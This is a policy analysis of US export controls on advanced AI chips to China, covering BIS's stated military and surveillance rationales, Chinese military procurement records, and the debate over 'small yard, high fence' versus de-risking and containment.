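Triolo objects that the October 2022 rule treated 16- and 14-nanometer logic chips as advanced when the leading factories were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometers, and he wants thresholds that move with the industry. His objection is strong if the controls are meant to protect only the frontier, but weaker if they are meant to keep as large a lead as possible, which could mean holding China at a fixed level. Before the rule came out, Rhodium Group inferred from Sullivan's speech that the administration wanted to freeze China's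 production at 14 nanometers rather than let the limit follow new technology.

In practice, officials did far less than they could have. Wolf saw no "broad decoupling agenda" in the October rule, which largely left older chips alone. Rasser and Wolf noted that Chinese companies could still rent advanced computing abroad unless the provider knew the computing would be used for weapons of mass destruction. The administration evidently weighed costs and trade against the size of the lead, but Sullivan had not explained how.

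Five months before the speech, Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* (2022) asked where the "responsible stopping point" for technology restrictions was. Klumpp and Hensing, who broadly support the maximum lead, later proposed that the US stay open to lifting some restrictions if China made a credible and lasting change in its conduct abroad. Sullivan offered no such condition in September 2022 and did not say how large a lead would be enough.

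## October 2022: weapons, military modernization and surveillance as the official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its chip rule on October 7, 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech. In the preamble, BIS described what China was doing with advanced chips and supercomputers and why the United States objected. It did not justify the rule by the size of America's lead.

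The broadest reason was military modernization. According to the preamble, China was using these systems to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. China was also using them to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. The last reason was surveillance. The agency wrote that China used AI tools "without regard for basic human rights" to monitor and track its citizens.

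Officials repeated these reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the agency, said his "north star" was to keep sensitive technologies with military applications from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, came a little closer to Sullivan's view when she said that American technological leadership was "about values as well as innovation".

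The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) kept the same reasons when it revised the rule in October 2023, but said more about AI. It wrote that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wanted such models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

### Why the rule sounds different from the speech

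The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS restrict exports on grounds of national security or foreign policy, so a rule's preamble has to connect the rule to one of them. BIS could have tried to use Sullivan's argument for this, because the act treats technological leadership as part of national security. The 2023 preamble does cite the act's passage on leadership, but as a reason for restraint, after saying that BIS had tried not to undercut American companies.

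BIS also has to give each item on its control list an official reason for control. It placed AI chips under "regional stability", a category for exports that could upset a region's military balance.

Trade law also gave the United States a reason to justify the controls on security grounds. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) generally forbid export bans but make an exception for essential security interests, including trade in goods that supply a military. They make no exception for keeping a lead over other countries. China brought a WTO complaint against the chip controls in December 2022, and the United States answered that national security was not for the WTO to judge. When a commenter warned that China might retaliate, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the controls were not "protective trade measures".

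Allies were another audience for the official reasons. BIS planned to submit the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on sensitive exports. The plan had little chance because members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. But the Japanese and Dutch governments also had to give their own companies a reason for lost sales, and they could more easily cite nuclear weapons than an American wish to lead.

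The official reasons can still be true. An official may want a large US lead because of what China's military could do if the US lacked one, and BIS saw no conflict between the two accounts. When a commenter quoted Sullivan's speech, the agency called it an example of the administration previewing its policy, then explained the controls by citing "the most sensitive national security activities" and human rights violations. In 2022 it had also written that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would itself be contrary to US national security. This is close to Sullivan's position, because BIS was objecting to the capability whatever China used it for.

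### Simulating weapons

China has not announced a nuclear test since 1996, so its weapons designers depend heavily on simulation. A simulation divides a warhead, or the air around a missile, into millions of small cells. For each cell, the computer calculates how pressure, temperature and motion change over a tiny step in time, and passes the results to the neighboring cells. Smaller cells give more detail but require much more computation. Halving their width creates eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, which makes sixteen times as much work.

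This work usually requires 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over many steps. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 80 feet by 65 with an 8-foot ceiling. NVIDIA lists the H200 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 1,500 H200s would reach the threshold, compared with about 5,100 of the older A100, at 19.5 trillion each.

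Simulation at this scale therefore needs thousands of advanced chips, but the limit on individual chips is poorly suited to restricting it. If BIS counted only 64-bit speed, the H200's total processing performance would be about 4,300 (67 × 64), below the limit of 4,800. The chip's actual score of about 15,800 comes from the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI uses. BIS seems to have designed the chip limit with AI in mind and left weapons simulation mainly to the separate rule on supercomputers.

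BIS aimed that rule at specific users, tightening restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. Four had been listed since 2015 over supercomputers that US officials believed were being used for "nuclear explosive activities". BIS had added five more in 2019 because of their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which do a billion billion operations a second.

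There is good evidence that China's weapons designers wanted American chips. In January 2023 Liza Lin and Dan Strumpf reported in The Wall Street Journal that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, although it had been on the US blacklist since 1997. They also found that at least 34 of its research papers from the previous decade mentioned American chips, and at least seven of those described work that could help maintain a nuclear stockpile.

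It is less clear how much the chips mattered. The 2022 preamble cites an American intelligence assessment that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but a country can build more warheads of an existing design without a better computer. The United States designed nearly all of its present warheads before 1992, on machines much slower than one H200 chip. But it could check its designs with more than a thousand test explosions, while China has carried out only about 45, so simulation is probably more useful to China.

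Chipmaking machines are even further removed from military use, because a factory must first use them to make chips. To show that the newest chips matter to the military, BIS pointed out that the latest type of transistor is naturally resistant to radiation, which is useful in military satellites.

### AI for decisions, targeting and logistics

To build military AI, a developer first trains a general model. The military or one of its contractors then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on their own data. Soldiers use the result to sort satellite images, pick out targets or plan supplies.

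These stages need very different amounts of compute. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips, but fine-tuning can be done on a single server. Eight H200s running at peak for seven months could do about one 700th of the arithmetic in a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is more than enough to adapt a model someone else has trained. A drone that recognizes vehicles may need just one small chip.

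An army can therefore skip the expensive stage if a domestic company has already completed it. Several of the best Chinese models are free to download. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, referred to DeepSeek models. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would have taken human planners 48 hours. The speed is the university's own figure, and it does not show that the assessments were good.

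The Pentagon's account of China's military use of AI is fairly cautious. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the department as saying that China kept investing during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, "decision-making assistance", cyber operations and information campaigns. But the department's analysts thought China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for what the PLA calls "intelligentized warfare", meaning the use of AI throughout its weapons, command and logistics.

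An army needs only a few servers to fine-tune an AI model, and a limit on chip sales can hardly stop it from getting them. Training the model takes far more chips. BIS could therefore hold back the models that an army adapts only by restricting the civilian companies that train them, such as chatbot makers.

### Cameras in Xinjiang

In a surveillance system, cameras send video to a computing center, software matches faces and license plates against police records, and officers act on the matches. When commenters raised human rights, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited its October 2019 decision to blacklist the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau and eighteen of its local branches. BIS had linked them to mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

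Paul Mozur and Don Clark reported in The New York Times in November 2020 that a computing center in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, was using chips from the American companies Intel and Nvidia to process surveillance data for the authorities.

A camera network that covers a region may need thousands of chips, but few of them have to be advanced. Each camera's video can be processed separately, so an operator can divide the work among many modest processors that exchange little data. Training a model to recognize faces also takes far less compute than training a leading language model. Police could therefore do most of this surveillance with chips below the 2022 limit, which makes it the weakest of the official reasons for banning only the most powerful chips. Surveillance still had a place in the licensing policy, because BIS based its presumption of denial partly on the foreign policy interest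 in promoting human rights.

### What purchase records show

Most of the public evidence on military use comes from Chinese procurement notices. Shortly before the rule, *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 24 contracts that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had awarded in 2020. The study could identify 97 AI chips in these contracts, nearly all designed by American companies, and found no orders for high-end Chinese alternatives.

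Journalists have since used the same method to check whether the controls worked. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites, appears most often. It has been on the Entity List since 2001. Beihang University, which works on military aviation and space programs, also appears.

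| Buyer | Nvidia chips | Terms | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | 2 H200s | Bought for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) | None reported |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | 16 H200s | Rented for seven months under two contracts | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | 8 A100s and 8 A800s | Rented | None reported |
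| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | At least 24 A100s | Rented for 375,000 yuan | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulation |
| Beihang | 4 A800s | Bought for 489,000 yuan | None reported |

The university in Xi'an could therefore use at least 58 restricted chips. The 24 A100s it rented for simulation have about half a percent of the computing speed in BIS's definition of a supercomputer. Researchers can still use them to study airflow over a wing or the strength of a part if they accept less detail or longer waits. The records don't prove that these jobs were military, and a management school is unlikely to run a weapons program.

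The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which the United States blacklisted in 2021, made an even smaller purchase. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that the center had awarded a contract in June 2026 for one batch of Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers, at a total cost of about $22,000. The notice gives only the general model name of the graphics cards, so they may have been a version that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, but a blacklisted center would still need a license to buy them.

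The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has the longest series of records. The commission found that PLA-linked units had repeatedly sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for uses including cybersecurity, AI development and nuclear simulation, according to *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026), a news report from Taiwan.

Together these records are strong evidence that Chinese military institutions want Nvidia's chips and can get some of them, but they are a poor guide to how many. Militaries don't publish their secret purchases, so the true number could be far higher. A tender without a record of the award shows only that someone wanted a chip. The notices also seldom record how a chip reached China, so it may have entered before the ban, through smuggling, or under a license given to another buyer.

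### Why restrict the whole country?

The stated dangers come from weapons laboratories, the army and the police, but the rule covers more than these. Its defenders justify the wider reach by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion. Older controls on what Americans could do for foreign weapons programs generally applied only if the Americans knew about the prohibited use. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China's policy had weakened these controls because sellers could no longer tell which goods were for the military. A year later, it told commenters that it agreed that trade with China was important, but that military-civil fusion had made purely civilian sales much harder to identify.

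BIS did not claim that every sale it restricted would help a weapons program. It acknowledged that some of the American support it banned for advanced chip factories in China might be unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, but it saw a "significant possibility" of a connection. Americans who disagreed could make their case in a license application, which moved the burden of proof from the government to the seller.

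Inspections could in principle distinguish civilian buyers from military ones, but American officials can inspect buyers in China only with Beijing's permission. On the day of the chip rule, BIS also announced that if a host government prevented such a check for 60 days, it would put the company on a list of buyers it could not verify. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List. This policy gave Beijing a reason to cooperate, but it would have done little about resellers.

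The best argument for a country-wide limit is that blacklisted buyers can use resellers. The nuclear weapons laboratory had been on the blacklist for 25 years and still bought American chips in China. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s from a little-known supplier in its own province. Once chips are on sale throughout a country, a blacklist mostly just makes listed buyers go through an intermediary. But the wider ban has gaps too. Exporting an A100 to any buyer in China requires a license, yet the university rented at least 32 of them. A country-wide limit reduces the number of chips in circulation and probably makes them more expensive, but a determined buyer can still get a few dozen.

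Critics reply that the Chinese military barely needs these chips. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese weapons mainly use older chips made in China, on which American controls would have little effect. BIS conceded that some weapons "may not rely on the most advanced" chips, which matches GAO's 2002 finding that the F-22's processor was generations old. But BIS said that the most advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. It did not say whether the missiles need the chips on board or only in the design work, which can be done on computers years older than the best available.

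Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a related argument to CNN in July 2025, saying that China's military did not need American chips and would not rely on them because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. This is sensible for weapons that must work in a war, but less convincing for research, since a laboratory can use a chip for as long as it lasts and keep the results if the supply ends. The procurement records also show that defense universities kept seeking Nvidia's chips after the ban had made the supply risky.

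The US commission says that Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail the best from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. It considers China's shortage of computing power large and attributes most of it to the American controls (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, argued in an interview that American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*).

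The commission's finding is about China as a whole, but an army needs fewer chips than a country. The Huawei 910C has roughly three-quarters of the H200's processing power, so a military laboratory could replace 60 H200s with about 80 910Cs, though it would have to adapt its software. Chinese companies have begun using domestic chips for much larger jobs. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five AI models trained on them. Chips are still in short supply. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, who gave his newest model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. But in a shortage, Beijing can supply the army before companies like MiniMax.

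The critics are therefore mostly right about direct purchases. China's military can meet its smaller needs with domestic or smuggled chips, and a ban makes this slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The defenders have the better argument when the military depends on something that requires thousands of chips, such as a large supercomputer or a leading AI model. A national shortage can then affect the military even if it gets chips first, because it can't adapt a model that no Chinese company has been able to train.

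If sellers can't tell civilian buyers from military ones, as the military-civil fusion argument holds, BIS has little basis for approving sales to civilian buyers. Yet since January 2026 it has considered H200 sales to China case by case, on condition that the buyer keeps blacklisted organizations and military users from accessing the chips remotely. That month, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school signed its two contracts for rented H200s. Baptista could not establish where those chips came from.

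## "Small yard, high fence": how narrow the controls were meant to be and became

Five days after BIS published the October 2022 chip rule, Jake Sullivan said at Georgetown University that the administration was now carrying out "small yard, high fence", an idea think tanks had discussed for years. It meant strict controls on a few critical technologies, with other trade left open. Less than four weeks before the speech, he had called for "as large of a lead as possible", a goal that concerns how far ahead the US stays in the technologies it controls rather than how many it controls. BIS extended the controls in 2023 and again in 2024, and officials kept calling the yard small.

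### From Gates's walls to Sullivan's yard

The idea comes from an effort to loosen export controls, mostly for the benefit of American allies. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010), Robert Gates, then the defense secretary, proposed "a system where higher walls are placed around fewer, more critical items". According to *Gates Pushes Arms Export Fixes* (2010), his deputy had promised "higher walls around fewer things" a week earlier to a gathering of the aerospace industry, whose biggest companies rely heavily on foreign sales. Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* traces the theme to a speech President Obama gave that March.

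That November, Wolf (2010), in *Prepared Text of Remarks of Assistant Secretary Kevin Wolf*, credited Gates with the phrase "higher fence around a smaller yard". The words "fence" and "yard" do not appear in Gates's prepared speech, but he may have used the phrase on another occasion.

Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations and Samm Sacks of CSIS shortened the phrase to "small yard, high fence" in 2018 and applied it to China. They also credited Gates. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, opposed the first Trump administration's moves to separate the American and Chinese technology industries. They wanted officials to select few technologies and protect them aggressively. Most of their advice was about Chinese investors and research partners, and they thought officials could identify the risky ones by checking who owned a company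 and whether it had large military contracts. In October 2022 BIS took nearly the opposite view of buyers, arguing that military-civil fusion had made civilian and military customers too hard to tell apart. Sullivan's controls therefore covered a narrow set of technologies but applied to every buyer in China.

*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) describes the new chip restrictions as "carefully tailored". The NZ Herald called them the most stringent US controls on technology exports to China in decades. Both descriptions are fair, since a narrow control can still be severe. Sullivan also said that "chokepoints for foundational technologies" had to be inside the yard. A chokepoint is something that only a few firms supply and that others cannot do without. For chips, it may be a machine, a piece of software or an engineer, so the yard included more than chips from the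 start.

### The case for keeping it small

Gates's main argument was about enforcement. As a senior CIA official in 1982, he was responsible for tracking illegal transfers of American technology, and found that the list of controlled goods was too long for his staff to monitor. They spent time on things "you could buy at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. By 2010 the government was reviewing tens of thousands of license applications a year for exports to European Union and NATO countries, and approving more than 95 percent. Assuming all cases took equally long, officials who dropped those easy ones could spend twenty times as long on each of the rest. The same reform would do less for chips going to China, where the hard part is catching smugglers.

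Narrow controls should also keep allies willing to cooperate, because they cost allied companies less. Gates described a British military transport plane that sat disabled in Australia for hours because the Australians needed American permission to repair it.

The chip controls are a poor example of narrow controls winning allied support. In October 2022, when the controls were narrowest, no other country joined. War on the Rocks reported that a major South Korean firm had called them "painful" and that European officials had criticized Washington for dictating policy. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls of their own the next year. In December 2024, after the US controls had widened, the US exempted both countries from parts of its new equipment rules and expected further controls from them in exchange, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips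 Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Bargaining seems to have mattered more than narrowness, although both governments would probably have refused to bargain over a ban on all chip trade with China.

The last argument is that losing Chinese sales could weaken American chip companies. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The US government could hardly replace that income, since federal purchases are less than 1 percent of Qualcomm's sales. Laskai and Sacks pointed out that chipmakers reinvest much of their Chinese profit in research, and CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warned that lost market share could undermine American firms over time. Research budgets held up over the first two years, but if a toolmaker loses its Chinese customers to a local competitor,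 the full effect might not appear for years.

### Who decides what belongs inside

The Obama administration wrote down its tests. Wolf described three tiers of goods:

- Tier 1: goods that give the US a critical military or intelligence advantage and come almost only from the US, along with weapons of mass destruction.
- Tier 2: goods that give a substantial advantage and come almost only from the US's partners and allies.
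- Tier 3: goods that give a significant advantage but are more widely available.

Officials tried the new approach on tanks and military vehicles. The State Department had licensed about 12,000 such items the year before, and Wolf expected roughly 74 percent to move to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules. Gates also wanted the 2010 plan to move goods to a lower tier as they became less sensitive.

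Sullivan gave his own tests in October 2024, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024). He said officials asked "at least four questions":

1. Which technologies are foundational to US national security, or are likely to become so?
2. Where does the US have a distinct advantage that its competitors are working hardest to erase, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
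3. Can competitors quickly find a substitute, at home or in another country?
4. How large a coalition could the US build and keep around the control?

The third and fourth questions can keep a technology out of the yard, much like the practical tests Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council described in 2022. The first two tend to let technologies in, because many promising technologies are "likely to become" important to security, and because under the second question the case for a control gets stronger as China tries harder to catch up. Sullivan named no test for the cost to American companies or for when a technology should leave the yard. He said the yard was small and that "we're not looking to expand it needlessly", which left room for expansions that officials considered necessary. BIS announced a large expansion less than six weeks later.

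Nobody outside the executive branch had set a firm boundary either. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Wolf noted that Congress had not defined national security beyond its traditional meaning. BIS writes the rules, but other agencies help to shape them. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) quote an official from the Biden administration who fought daily to keep the yard small and who named the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies as "all pushing the yard outward". Some members of Congress also wanted broader restrictions. Marco Rubio, then a senator, called the administration's limits on American investment in China "almost laughable" because they were so narrow. Companies opposed the controls, but an official who keeps a good off the list can be blamed if it later turns up in a Chinese weapon.

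### Why a lead in chips pulls in other things

It is difficult for the US to seek the largest possible lead in chips while leaving everything else alone, because making chips depends on many other technologies. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data quickly. Engineers design the processor with specialized software. A factory makes it with machines that deposit thin layers of material, print patterns on them, etch them and check the results. The machines need spare parts, repairs and people who know how to run them.

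If BIS blocks only finished chips, Chinese companies will try to make their own, and any input they can still buy will help them. An official who wants a two-generation lead can tolerate some of this, but one who wants the largest possible lead has a reason to restrict every input that China cannot easily replace.

Some of the earliest controls applied to people. The American Institute of Physics reported that the October 2022 limits on Americans' work for advanced Chinese chipmakers put staff already in China at immediate risk of breaking the law.

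Until December 2024, BIS restricted fast AI processors but not sales of HBM as a separate product. Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Gregory Allen as saying that Chinese firms could still acquire "massive volumes" of it, which they could pair with Chinese processors. BIS closed that route by limiting memory speed per unit of area. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, gives the limit as 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, which is low enough to cover much more than the newest memory. Each of the six memory stacks in an H200 moves about 800 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a stack would have to cover 400 square millimeters, more than three times its real size, to escape the rule.

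The machines that print patterns are harder to deal with. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses older immersion machines and prints a single layer in several passes, each adding part of the pattern. This gives finer lines than one pass could, but each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work. AEI still calls the workaround an urgent security problem, because China could use it to make Huawei's AI chips at scale. It recommends restricting the older machines and their servicing as well. In July 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres argued in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* that the controls had slowed China but that this older equipment was helping it narrow the gap.

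In December 2024 BIS also restricted some programs that let less advanced machines make advanced chips. It confirmed that the controls cover software keys, the codes that unlock a program or renew its license, so a Chinese company may need American permission to keep using a program it already has.

China's reaction also helped widen the controls. In the preamble to the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said China had responded to the earlier restrictions by building more factories and funding its own toolmakers, and gave this as a reason for new controls. When BIS blocks exports of American tools, Chinese toolmakers gain customers, which gives BIS a reason to restrict what those toolmakers buy.

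### Two years of additions

The outline of the growth is clear from BIS's own history of its rules and from the figures in Lind and Mastanduno:

| | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fast processors with fast connections | Processors with slower connections, such as the A800 and H800 | High-bandwidth memory |
| Equipment and software | Certain tools for making advanced chips | Several dozen more technologies and materials | 24 types of equipment and 3 types of software |
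| Countries | China | 43 more countries for chips | Wider reach over tools made in other countries |
| Companies | Tighter limits on 28 already listed | 13 added to the Entity List | 140 added to the Entity List |

The last column comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), in which the agency also said the new rules underscored its "small yard, high fence" strategy. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the law firm Covington counted eight new and eight revised entries on the control list.

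The rules also came to cover more foreign-made equipment. US export law usually doesn't apply to a foreign-made machine if American parts are only a small share of its value. In October 2023 BIS removed that allowance for advanced lithography equipment, which prints the patterns on chips. The December 2024 rule covered certain other foreign tools bound for China if they contained any American chips, though the exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands applied.

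These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Buyers in many of the 43 countries could still expect approval. The 140 companies included chip factories, toolmakers and investment firms, so they belonged to the industry BIS was already targeting. But a listing often covers all goods under US export rules, including ordinary ones, rather than just a few critical technologies.

The length of the rules is a worse measure of how broad they are. A total ban on selling chips to China would be very short, and BIS pointed out that carefully limited controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* estimates that the rules grew by "the better part of a thousand pages" in the 30 months up to the worldwide licensing plan of January 2025, and calls the small yard a "polite fiction".

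A better measure would be how much ordinary trade the controls stopped, but BIS's history of the rules doesn't give a figure. The technologies the yard was meant to protect changed little between 2022 and 2024. They were still advanced chips, supercomputers and the means of making chips. But BIS thought it had to control more inputs, companies and countries to protect them.

### Did the yard grow, or only the fence?

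Geoffrey Gertz, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, thought the strategy had failed on its own terms. In The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), he wrote that its goals of changing the balance of technological power and not upending the world economy were "inherently in conflict". He expected the Trump administration to use at full force the tools that Biden had used reluctantly. Lind and Mastanduno thought in 2025 that he had been right, citing the addition of another 80 Chinese companies to the Entity List. Since then BIS has reopened sales of the H200 to China and restricted remote access to chips abroad, so his forecast fits some controls much better than others.

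Triolo uses the name "Sullivan Doctrine" for the combination of a small yard and the largest possible lead, and finds the two contradictory. Triolo argues that the yard came to cover whole supply chains, including those for drugs, wind turbines and electric cars, because Sullivan had also called biotechnology and clean energy matters of national security. This overstates the yard's reach, since calling an industry important to security does not restrict its exports, and the chip rules did not cover wind turbines.

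Triolo makes a better case against the memory controls. The October 2022 rule restricted tools for factories making storage chips with 128 or more layers, or more advanced working memory. Memory doesn't need the most advanced lithography, so Chinese factories could turn to Chinese tools. Triolo says local toolmakers gained experience in these factories that they can use to improve their machines for making processors. He would lift all the controls on memory. That seems reasonable for storage chips, which have only a weak link to military AI, but not for HBM, because a shortage of it directly limits how many AI chips China can build.

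Lind and Mastanduno expected the yard to grow because earlier controls had. From 1949 to 1994 the US, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Officials meant those controls to be selective too. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons they spread: Soviet civilian industry supported the military, presidents used the controls to punish Soviet conduct, and politicians attacked any apparent gap. In the 1970s the Defense Department also shifted its focus from finished products to the knowledge needed to make them, much as BIS later moved from chips to chipmaking. By the 1980s it was defending controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Gates had been tracking Radio Shack goods at about the same time, so his call for fewer items was partly a lesson from CoCom.

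They also argue that a larger yard is harder to enforce and drives partners away. CoCom's history is good evidence that controls tend to spread, but weaker evidence that spreading makes them fail. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its embargo was narrow, and by a Defense Department estimate the US lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But in the 1970s its members were also granting thousands of exceptions a year, and the Soviet Union eventually had about a thousand agents stealing technology. A shorter list might have helped officials watch the most important goods, but it wouldn't have stopped the theft or the exceptions.

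Defenders of the controls reply that BIS was closing loopholes around the same few technologies, which is how The Asia Group read the December 2024 rules. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, a 2026 answer to Triolo, argues that the fence is too low rather than the yard too large. It cites an indictment over $2.5 billion in sales involving the American server maker Supermicro as evidence that smugglers could defeat paper checks by relabeling shipments in a rented warehouse. The essay supports a bill to verify the location of exported chips. If officials could confirm that chips sold to Abu Dhabi were still there, they would have less need for licenses in other countries. The argument applies well to October 2023, when BIS extended its rules to dozens of countries largely because it couldn't track where chips went next.

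The reply explains most of the additions well. The A800 was a way around the first chip limit, resellers in third countries were a way around the second, and HBM helped China build chips it could not buy. But on this reasoning almost any input to chipmaking could count as a loophole, including the older machines AEI now wants to restrict, and officials cannot safely leave any loophole open as long as the aim is the largest possible lead.

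Some of what BIS did in December 2024 also went beyond closing loopholes. In the press release that invoked the small yard, the agency said its two main objectives were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair China's development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". As BIS worded it, the second objective was not limited to advanced chips.

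## 2023 and 2024: reducing risk or containing China

Less than six months after the chip rule, Western leaders settled on the term "de-risking" for their policy toward China, which suggested that China could keep developing while they reduced specific risks. The Chinese government called the same policy containment, which suggested that the aim was to hold China back.

De-risking means reducing particular security risks and dependencies while keeping most trade. If it succeeds, China can still become richer and more advanced, but it gets less foreign help in a few dangerous fields. Containment means holding back a rival's economic and technological growth as a whole, so it succeeds if China ends up weaker. Decoupling means separating the two economies, whatever happens to China's growth. People can support decoupling without seeing China as a military threat. In a collection of responses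 to a Sullivan speech from Brookings, one commentator wrote that "Decoupling is essential" even if China disarmed tomorrow, because its economic influence would still damage American liberty and prosperity.

Each aim should leave different evidence:

| | De-risking | Decoupling | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian chips | Exempt if sellers can tell civilian buyers from military ones | Restricted along with most other trade | Restricted because they help China grow |
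| Aims stated in private | Stopping particular weapons, users or dependencies | Independence from China | Slowing China down |
| Trading controls away | Possible if China removes the danger | Unlikely, since separation is the aim | Possible only for a very large concession |
| Wider economy | Officials try to limit the damage | Trade falls sharply | Officials want broad damage to China |

Two of these tests are weaker than they look. A government worried only about China's military may still restrict civilian chips if it can't tell military buyers from civilian ones, which was BIS's argument in 2022. Officials might also refuse to bargain either because they won't accept a real danger or because they don't want China to catch up.

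### The official case

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on March 30, 2023, that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest (*Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations*). She considered most trade with China "un-risky" but worried a great deal about what Europe bought there, including 98 percent of its rare earths, 93 percent of its magnesium and 97 percent of its lithium. She wanted Europe to make its industry more resilient, use its existing trade tools faster, develop new ones for sensitive technologies, and work more closely with partners.

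Her idea of risk therefore included both China cutting off supplies and China's army using foreign technology. The American chip controls address only the military danger. They do not make the US less dependent on Chinese minerals, and they gave Beijing a reason to exploit that dependence. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted more and more critical minerals.

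Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen gave the fullest American denial of containment on April 20, 2023, in *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*. She said that the security measures were not meant to gain a commercial advantage or to "stifle China's economic and technological modernization". She argued that a growing China that followed international rules would be good for the US, and that a full separation of the two economies would be "disastrous for both countries". Trade between them had passed $700 billion in 2021. But she also said that the US would not compromise on security, even at a cost to its own economy.

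A week later Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, borrowed von der Leyen's phrase and said the US was for "de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". He denied Beijing's charge that the controls were a "technology blockade" and said they covered a "narrow slice of technology" that could tilt the military balance. He did not repeat his demand of seven months earlier for "as large of a lead as possible".

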